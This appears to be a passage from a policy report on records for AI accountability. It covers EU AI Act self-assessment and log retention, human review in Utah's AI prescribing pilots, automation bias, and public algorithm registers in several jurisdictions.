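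This distinction seems strange, because a rejected applicant loses much the same thing whether the warehouse belongs to a council or a supermarket. Separate EU law will probably require the chain to do a data protection impact assessment, which covers some of the same issues. The omnibus lets deployers that must do both assessments refer from one to the other instead of repeating material. However, the data protection assessment does not normally go to a regulator.

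After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the ranker's performance, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. (Article 73 covers serious incidents separately.) A regulator could use this monitoring to establish when the provider first heard of a problem and how long it took to act. However, the supermarket finds out only how its 50 new workers perform, not how the 3,950 people it turned away would have performed, so a ranker that rejects good applicants could look accurate in monitoring reports for years.

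### When harm surfaces after the logs are gone

Suppose the provider puts the ranker on the market in January 2028 and the chain uses it in March. A woman with a four-year employment gap scores 31 and hears nothing more. The company holding the logs deletes them six months later, in September. In the summer of 2029, a trade union collects 300 similar stories and complains to the regulator.

The regulator can demand the technical documentation until January 2038 and read how the provider tested for career gaps and what it found. But the logs are gone, so the regulator cannot learn from them what the woman scored, which version of the ranker scored her, or whether the chain had changed the settings. Without the logs, nothing in the records the Act requires connects the product described in the documentation to her rejection. The investigators would have to rely on whatever the chain's personnel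 department and the applicants had happened to keep.

They might run the 300 applications through the ranker again, which would give good evidence of how the model treats career gaps, provided they could still get the right model. Article 18, which sets the ten-year rule, covers technical documentation, quality management documents, papers from outside assessors and the declaration of conformity, but not the model file or the training data. By 2029 the provider may have replaced the model several times, and the documents could remain after the model they describe is gone. An order from the AI Office to retain data, where it has jurisdiction, would preserve only what still exists.

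There are good reasons not to keep such logs for ten years. They may contain people's names, work histories and scores, and EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A decade of rejected applications would also be a target for thieves. However, six months is only the minimum. Articles 19 and 26, which cover logs kept by providers and deployers respectively, require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a regulator could argue that hiring software needs longer.

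The draft logging standard supports that argument. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the standard would require the provider to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Losing a job to someone else looks irreversible because the job is hard to get back, but the provider makes the initial assessment. A provider that wants to limit storage costs can conclude that the harm is reversible and record its reasons.

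A sensible compromise would be to delete names and applications after six months but keep each score for several years, along with the version number, the date and a few relevant facts such as the length of any career gap. The regulator in 2029 could then test for a pattern across thousands of applicants. Keeping only hashes of the deleted records, as some designs in the previous section do, would be much less useful because the regulator could not tell from them whether women scored lower.

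### The provider marks its own work

Before selling the ranker, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For some products this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose. For hiring software the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider does the whole assessment itself.

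The provider first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and documenting products, complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to see whether the ranker meets the requirements on matters such as risk, data, logging and accuracy. Finally, it checks that the way it developed the ranker and the way it will monitor it match the documentation. If the ranker passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the ranker starts scoring applicants. The provider must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial modification.

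The official case for self-assessment is mainly about expertise. A recital in the Act, one of the paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons, notes that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and that AI poses different risks. An engineer who can tell whether a lift is safe may not know how to tell whether a ranking is unfair to women. The recital presents self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase. Approved assessors are also in short supply, and the omnibus cites delays in setting up the national framework for conformity assessment as one reason compliance has been harder than lawmakers expected.

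Cost and speed also favor self-assessment. The provider already has the data and knows the system, whereas an outside assessor would charge for the time spent learning it, and that fee would be hardest on small companies. A provider might make several substantial modifications a year, and if each had to wait for a notified body, it might put off improvements, including ones that make the ranker fairer. A provider that assesses itself can still be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover for giving a regulator false or misleading information.

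However, the provider wants to pass. It chooses what to test, sets the limit for acceptable risk, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. At each of these steps, an honest company can persuade itself to be lenient, and a dishonest one can make up the results. Drug manufacturers falsified records even though they knew that government inspectors might visit. The ranker's conformity assessment involves no outsider, whereas even the lightest of the frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed involves an outside auditor.

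Using a notified body would help only to a limited extent, because the provider would still pay for the assessment and the assessor would still start from documents the provider wrote. But an assessor with a reputation to protect and no sales target for the ranker would at least have asked why the limit was 90%.

Self-assessment seems defensible if regulators regularly ask to see the files rather than wait for complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring software after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. For now, a provider of hiring software cannot get a notified body's assessment under the Act, even if it wants one. The omnibus lists the types of system that notified bodies can apply to assess, and the only ones from the Act's list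 of high-risk uses are biometric.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the ranker, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The articles on conformity assessment and post-market monitoring are not in the postponed sections, but in practice they are delayed too, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are postponed.

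Systems already on the market get a much larger concession. If the provider starts selling the ranker before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if it significantly changes the design after that date. Under the omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so the provider could keep selling the same ranker to new customers in 2029 with no additional obligations. A supermarket could then lawfully use it to reject thousands of people, even if none of the records in the table exist for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

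How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Hiring software changes often, and a provider that retrains its model on new data could argue that the design is the same. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigning old products afterwards, even if a redesign would fix a problem.

Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without such a standard, the company must decide for itself what counts as an adequate log or risk file, and its regulator may disagree. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and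 the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be adopted. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers six months to build what it requires, or less if that date slips as earlier deadlines did. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026.

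These technical standards will largely determine what a regulator finds in a file, and outsiders have had trouble following how they are developed. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, urged the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Until companies have to hand over these records, it is hard to judge whether they can produce them. The omnibus describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", but lawmakers were justifying a delay, and they relied partly on consulting the companies that would benefit from it. Experiments by Dai and colleagues offer more direct evidence about logging. A widely used program for running AI agents left gaps in its records without any tampering. A conventional scoring model is much simpler to log than an agent. But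 if the provider builds its ranker as an agent that opens applications, searches for past employers and writes its own notes, it could find gaps in a log it believed complete. The six-month retention period may have ended before anyone compares that log with another source.

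## Records of human oversight: AI prescribing in Utah

Many rules for AI depend on a person checking a system's output, and how well the person checks is harder to record than the output itself. In Utah, physicians are checking an AI system that prescribes medicine. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there on 5 October 2026 for people with mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face, and the system chooses a treatment to apply to the skin.

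The physicians' role shrinks as the pilot goes on. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage instead covers roughly the next 500 patients. The binding version is in the safety protocol attached to Nolla's agreement with the state.

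That agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), suspends some licensing rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla may give patient data to state-vetted auditors to validate its figures, but must first remove anything that identifies individuals. The auditors could then recalculate how often physicians agreed with the system, but would find it harder to learn whether a particular patient later saw another doctor about a bad reaction. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover things like the number of patients served and any outcomes the company has observed.

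### What the earlier pilot has shown

Nolla's pilot is too new to provide much evidence, but Utah has run a similar one since January 2026, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. They then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients retrospectively, and after that 5–10% of renewals each month.

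In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

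At these rates, out of 1,000 requests the system would recommend renewing 720. The first physician would approve about 655 of those, and neither physician would approve about 22. But the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed some of the approved renewals, they might have objected to a few.

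The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because doctors disagree, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the system and all the doctors share. Some shared mistakes are likely if they all rely on the same incomplete file.

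The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains how a file could be incomplete. Doctronic checks a patient's prescriptions against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. A full health record might also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes. If a hospital stops a patient's blood pressure tablets, the old prescription may still appear active in the pharmacy data. Unless the patient mentions the change, the system may recommend a renewal and the physician may approve it, which would raise the agreement rate. The office decided to encourage patients to share their full records but not require them to, partly because many ordinary renewals are also approved with little information.

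About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of, and a patient who goes to an emergency department may not think to tell the company.

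The early stages are also too small to rule out rare errors. If perfect reviewers found no dangerous prescription among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% confidence limit). For Doctronic's first 250, the limit is 1.2%. Later sampling also does little to catch rare errors. If ten of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none.

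### What would show that a review took place

The Doctronic agreement sets out what the company must report to the state each month. The table compares these requirements with the evidence an outsider would want about the physicians' reviews.

| Evidence | What Doctronic must report or do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases | The file as it appeared to the physician |
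| Time spent | Nothing specific | Opening and closing times for each case |
| Changes made | How often physicians agreed, for approvals and denials separately | The decision before and after each change |
| Reasons | Trends that its physicians noticed | A reason for each decision, including approvals |
| Authority to stop the system | The state or the company can end the pilot at any time | Any power for a reviewing physician to suspend it |
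| Patient outcomes | Complaints and adverse outcomes it knows about | Follow-up of patients who did not complain |

The state can ask for more, and has. Doctronic has supplied analyses of the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the system. The cases were rated by medical risk, and none was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". These analyses are useful, but they leave out cases in which a physician wrongly agreed with the system. Doctronic also promised to log every decision point in the AI system, but its promise does not mention the physicians' decisions.

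A doctor's name on a prescription is weak evidence of human oversight in this case, because the named doctor may never have opened the patient's file. The agreement protects physicians from some disciplinary action when they rely on the system and act only as the named prescriber, without dealing with the patient. There may be good practical reasons for this, since a pharmacy expects a prescriber's name.

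The amount of review in the second stage is also unclear. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would sample 10% of cases. The parties can amend the agreement in writing, so both accounts could be accurate at different times. A patient would need the current version to know which applies.

One clear improvement came from outsiders who could read Doctronic's drug list but had no access to the review records. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards publicly criticised several drugs on the list. The office then proposed removing one of them, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and physician visits for others, including blood thinners. The slides for the licensing board confirm that one drug came off the list. Clinical experts had vetted the list before the launch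 but had missed or accepted the problem that the outsiders found.

The state has since sought more independent evidence. It started an outside evaluation of Doctronic, and the pilots that began in October also had outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A physician's approval rate cannot show whether she reviews an AI system's prescriptions carefully. Suppose she approves 980 of 1,000. Her rate is 98% whether the system made 20 mistakes and she caught them all, or it made 100 and she caught 20, so that 80 patients received the wrong treatment.

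An evaluator could find out by adding 25 planted errors to her queue. These are invented patients whose files contain a good reason to refuse the prescription, for example a pregnant woman for whom the system has recommended a retinoid cream. The evaluator makes sure that no pharmacy receives them. If the physician catches 20 of the 25, her estimated catch rate is 80%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

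(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number planted (25), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 61% to 91%. The physician who let 80 mistakes through had a catch rate of 20%, far below this range, so the test makes that explanation very unlikely.

The evaluator can also estimate how many real mistakes got past her. If her 20 real rejections were all correct and she catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, a catch rate of 80% means that the system made about 25 mistakes and she missed five. At the bottom of the interval, she missed about 13, and at the top, about two. Planting 100 errors and finding that she caught 80 would narrow the interval to about 71–87%, but it would take much more of her time.

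The second assumption is the weak one, because planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, especially if the company that sells the system writes them, and a physician who knows about the test may read more carefully while it lasts. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can improve detection. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The catch rate for planted errors is therefore probably higher than the rate for real ones, but it is still much better evidence than an approval rate. The Doctronic agreement does not require such a test.

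### How people review automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should count against it, and medical training does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

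Training people about AI does not seem to be enough either. In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a chatbot, and half received advice with errors inserted into three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. The trial was small and used only written cases, but many of the physicians followed the bad advice even though they knew that such systems make mistakes.

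The design of the review form matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Similarly, if a physician must write a paragraph to refuse a prescription but can approve it with one click, the record contains good reasons for every refusal but may contain fewer refusals than it should. Asking physicians for a short reason for a random sample of approvals would reduce the difference in effort.

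None of these experiments measured physicians renewing prescriptions, where the stakes are real and a careless doctor can lose her licence. But they suggest that a reviewer's attention has to be tested rather than assumed from her qualifications.

### Does a human check excuse a poor system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, much of the blame falls on that person rather than on those who chose the system. Green would require agencies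 to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. They made this argument three months into the pilot, before the state had published any results. They were relying on the existence of a review and had little evidence of its quality.

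Still, Utah's approach meets some of Green's demands. Physicians review everything at first, the company must show consistent safety before the review loosens, and the state can cancel the pilot. Green would probably also ask for evidence that the physicians notice errors, because the decision to loosen the review depends on their judgements.

There is evidence that human reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused a risk tool to display wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault. They had other information about the families and could notice when a score did not fit.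 A physician who sees only what the AI system has gathered is much less likely to notice such errors.

Another reply to Green is that ordinary practice may be no better. The Utah office points out that a covering doctor often approves a queue of refill requests with little attention to each. If so, Doctronic should be compared with that doctor, whose reviews don't seem to be tested with planted errors either. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing the institutions around them on that assumption. This seems the most useful response, and it makes records of the overseers' own performance more important.

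### What the law counts as oversight

Utah may soon define meaningful review in law. Draft language that the state posted on 24 November 2026 would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The later stages of both pilots would not meet this definition, because the review comes after the prescription. The draft puts systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review in a separate class, but does not ban them. It has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

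Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, is broader and less specific. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

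Most of these requirements concern what the overseer can do. A provider that showed a regulator a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias could reasonably argue that it had complied. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum rate for catching errors, and it does not require testing overseers with planted errors. Nor does it require a record of what the overseer saw or why she agreed. The Act's general logging duties might cover some of this, depending on how a provider interprets them. The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course on AI and would probably have met a requirement to be aware of automation bias, but the errors still lowered their scores.

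Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify these people. For Utah's 97% figure, by contrast, approval by one of two physicians was enough.

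If each person catches 80% of false matches and they err independently, together they miss only 4%. But if both look at the same blurred photograph, or the second can see that the first has already said yes, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case they still miss 20%. The Act does not define "separately" precisely enough to settle whether the second person may see the first one's answer, and two names in a log would not show whether they had. The double check also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to arrest or detention.

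## Public registers of algorithms and models

The records described so far are useful only to someone who already knows that a system exists. Nolla's patients know that software chose their acne cream, but a person whose benefit claim goes to a fraud investigator may not know that an algorithm selected it. Governments have set up public registers partly to let people know that such systems exist. The registers are hard to compare because an entry represents something different in each.

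| Register | What one entry stands for | Who files | Size or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A tool that a public body uses or is trying out | Central government bodies | 136 records (August 2026) |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | An algorithm, or sometimes several | Public bodies | 1,421 descriptions (April 2026) |
| China's generative AI filings | A service or application offered to the public | Companies | About 868 services and 530 applications (April 2026) |
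| New York's developer register | A company | Large frontier developers | Deadline 1 January 2027 |
| EU database | A high-risk system, or a public authority's use of one | Providers and public authorities | Duty starts in practice in December 2027 |

### Government algorithms in the Netherlands

The Dutch register grew out of a childcare benefits scandal. Algorithms played a central role in flagging people as potential fraudsters, and officials wrongly accused thousands of them, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to the lower house of parliament, dates the register's launch to 2022 and traces it partly to a parliamentary motion.

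A register might have given those families limited help. A parent who knew about the algorithm could have asked whether it had flagged her, and a lawyer with several such clients could have looked for what they had in common. If the entry had listed the factors behind the score, a journalist could have asked why each was included. But officials who believed their tool was fair would have described it as fair, and no entry would have named the families it had flagged.

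One current entry in the Algorithm Register covers a tool used with new healthcare providers. They fill in a form for the health inspectorate, and a decision tree in a system called NiZo helps the inspectorate decide which of them to look at first. The entry categorises the tool as an "impactful algorithm", lists it as in use, names a data protection impact assessment, and gives 16 April 2026 as the date of the last change. A care provider can learn from the entry that fixed rules affect how soon an inspector contacts it. A journalist can ask for the assessment, and the data protection authority can demand it and check whether it predates the tool. Checking whether the rules pick out the right providers would also require the inspection results.

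Other entries offer less information. Amsterdam's entry for "shape recognition" is a general overview of several kinds of image analysis, including one that detects waste. The city is using these systems, but the field for an impact assessment reads "Field not filled in". This may mean that nobody did an assessment, or that somebody did one but didn't record it in the register. Because the entry covers several algorithms, counting entries does not give the number of algorithms.

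The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the number of descriptions rose by 37%, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, while the number of participating organisations rose by only 8%, to 507. That is still fewer than three algorithms per organisation on average, which seems low given that the organisations include large cities and the customs service, though many of the others are probably small.

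The best evidence on what was missing comes from the Dutch audit office, which found in October 2024 that only 5% of the government's AI systems were in the register, DutchNews.nl reported. Ewout Irrgang, speaking for the office, saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a risky system would have to meet the EU's tougher rules. This also matters for the register because Dutch policy concentrates on impactful and high-risk systems, and the organisation that would have to write the entry is usually the first to judge which systems those are.

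In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) for government organisations to be legally required to register their algorithms. Until then registration had rested on cabinet policy, and *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a guide by the software vendor Hermiq, describes the timetable for a legal duty as still evolving. Ministries have set their own targets. The economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer that by the end of 2025 each of its organisations should have finished its inventory and published all its high-risk AI systems, plus at least one impactful algorithm if it had any. An organisation with twenty impactful algorithms could therefore have met the target for those algorithms by publishing one, although the ministry wanted the rest in the register by March 2026. Struycken, the state secretary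 at the justice ministry, gave parliament a count that excluded the independent supervisory bodies in his field, which register their own algorithms.

### Government algorithms in Britain

The UK's standard is a template for describing a tool, and the government publishes the completed records on its website. Each record has two tiers. The first is a short plain-language description with a contact address. The second covers who is responsible for the tool, why they use it, how it fits into a decision, how people review its output and appeal against it, what data it uses, and what risks its owners have considered.

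The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires ministerial and non-ministerial departments, as well as agencies that deal with the public, to file records of certain tools. The standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector, such as local councils. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or if it interacts with the public directly. This includes pilots but not earlier experiments. The requirement also depends on how a tool is used. For example, software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if a department uses it on an archive, but may need one if it reads application forms, because people whose handwriting it reads poorly could miss out on a benefit.

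An entry in the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* describes a tool that automatically evaluates students' applications for advanced learner loans. A student who has been refused can learn from the entry that software was involved, and she should be able to find in the fields on review and appeals whether a person looked at such cases and how to object. A journalist could compare the stated eligibility rules with refused students' accounts. The department's auditors could also sample refusals and check whether the human review described in the record took place. The student cannot do this, so she has to rely on the department's own account, though it is much more specific than most.

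For years, few departments filed records. The repository held seven in March 2024, and in a National Audit Office survey only eight of 32 organisations said they were "always or usually compliant with the standard", according to Computer Weekly. Ministers had announced in February 2024 that departments would have to comply. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will send in their records straight away.

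A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that too few departments were reporting. There were 33 records at the time, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Publication then sped up, reaching 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by about April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside compilation, counted 136 records from 73 public bodies by August.

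In *Working in the open*, the Government Digital Service, the agency in charge, reports that departments have published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025, which "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That is hard to accept, because the claim excludes the departments' agencies, any tools the departments did not identify, and any they started using after March 2025, nine months before the work was finished.

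The standard also does not cover all government AI. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister cited the standard, which he said covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The repository also includes Redbox, a chatbot for staff at the trade department, which probably did not need a record. The total therefore includes some tools outside the mandatory scope and omits an unknown number within it.

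### Filing with a regulator in China

China's registers exist mainly so that the state can supervise companies, and the public sees only a small part of what the companies file. Companies file their algorithms with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and providers of generative AI must also make a separate filing with its provincial offices (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). A chatbot company therefore has to make both filings, but a company whose product doesn't generate content makes only the first.

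The algorithm filing began with the recommendation systems that choose which videos or articles people see. Under rules in force since March 2022, a provider whose service can influence public opinion must report its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm, and a self-assessment. It has ten working days after launch to file, so the filing is closer to notification than permission. The regulator publishes the algorithm's name, its owner and a short account of how it works, but not the self-assessment.

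Filing a generative AI service is much more like getting a licence. The company submits a safety assessment for officials to examine, and generally waits for the filing to go through before opening a chatbot to the public. Both systems apply to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. This test concerns influence over many people at once, so it may not cover a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's loan software, even though a mistake by either could seriously harm a person.

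By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, and local regulators had registered 435 applications that use a filed model, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added 48 services and 46 applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. If none has dropped out, the totals at the end of April were 868 services and 530 applications.

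Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was on China's list of filed services by April 2025. The published entry gives the name of the service, the company, its location, a filing number and a date. A citizen can use it to check that DeepSeek's chatbot has completed the filing process, and that a developer who says an app runs on a filed model has named one on the list. A journalist can see how quickly each province clears its companies. Neither can find out what officials asked the model, how it answered, or whether the version now in use is the one they examined. The regulator holds the safety assessment and can compare it with what the service does.

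Missing entries are easier to detect for chatbots in China than for government algorithms. Anyone in China can find chatbots in an app store and check whether each has a filing number, but the public has no similar way to browse the software used in a benefits office.

### Registering a developer in New York

New York is setting up a register of companies. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which becomes Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office called DIGIT. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

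The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue below that threshold that used investors' money to train an equally powerful model would not have to register, but it would have to report critical safety incidents.

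The short statement set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded one need only list owners of 50% or more, so a developer that goes public might no longer have to name any owners. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially.

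None of the listed items concerns a particular model. A company could register in December, release three models the following year, withdraw one and keep a fourth for its own staff, all without changing its entry. A register of models would need four entries, each with a name, version and status, and someone would have to update them as the models changed. The statute lets the office decide what other information the form must contain, so officials could ask for a list of models without a new law.

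Under other parts of the Act, developers must publish a report when they release a model, and large developers must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), which reports the governor's announcement, describes these as quarterly assessments, although a developer can agree on a different schedule with the office. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The public would therefore find a developer's name in the register and its reports on its own website, but would not be able to see the summaries.

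The Act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but it does not tell the office to judge whether the company or its models are safe before accepting one, so registration is not a sign of approval. A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document, which might include the statement.

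The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The deadline is still ahead in early December 2026, so a company's absence from the list is not yet evidence of noncompliance. From January, a journalist could compare the list with the companies known to train the largest models. These are few and mostly famous, so a missing name would stand out, but to judge whether a company had to file, she would often have to estimate its revenue or the computing power behind its model. Officials can demand better evidence if they have the staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire only seven weeks before the portal opened.

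### The EU's database

Under Article 49 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that deploy such a system will have to register their use of it. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database and opens most of it to the public.

The job-applicant ranker from the earlier example would have an entry with its purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is on sale, and the provider's declaration of conformity. If a city council used the ranker, the council's entry would add summaries of its fundamental-rights and data protection assessments. A supermarket using the same product would have no entry. A rejected applicant could look up the ranker once the employer had told her about it.

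Providers and authorities enter systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

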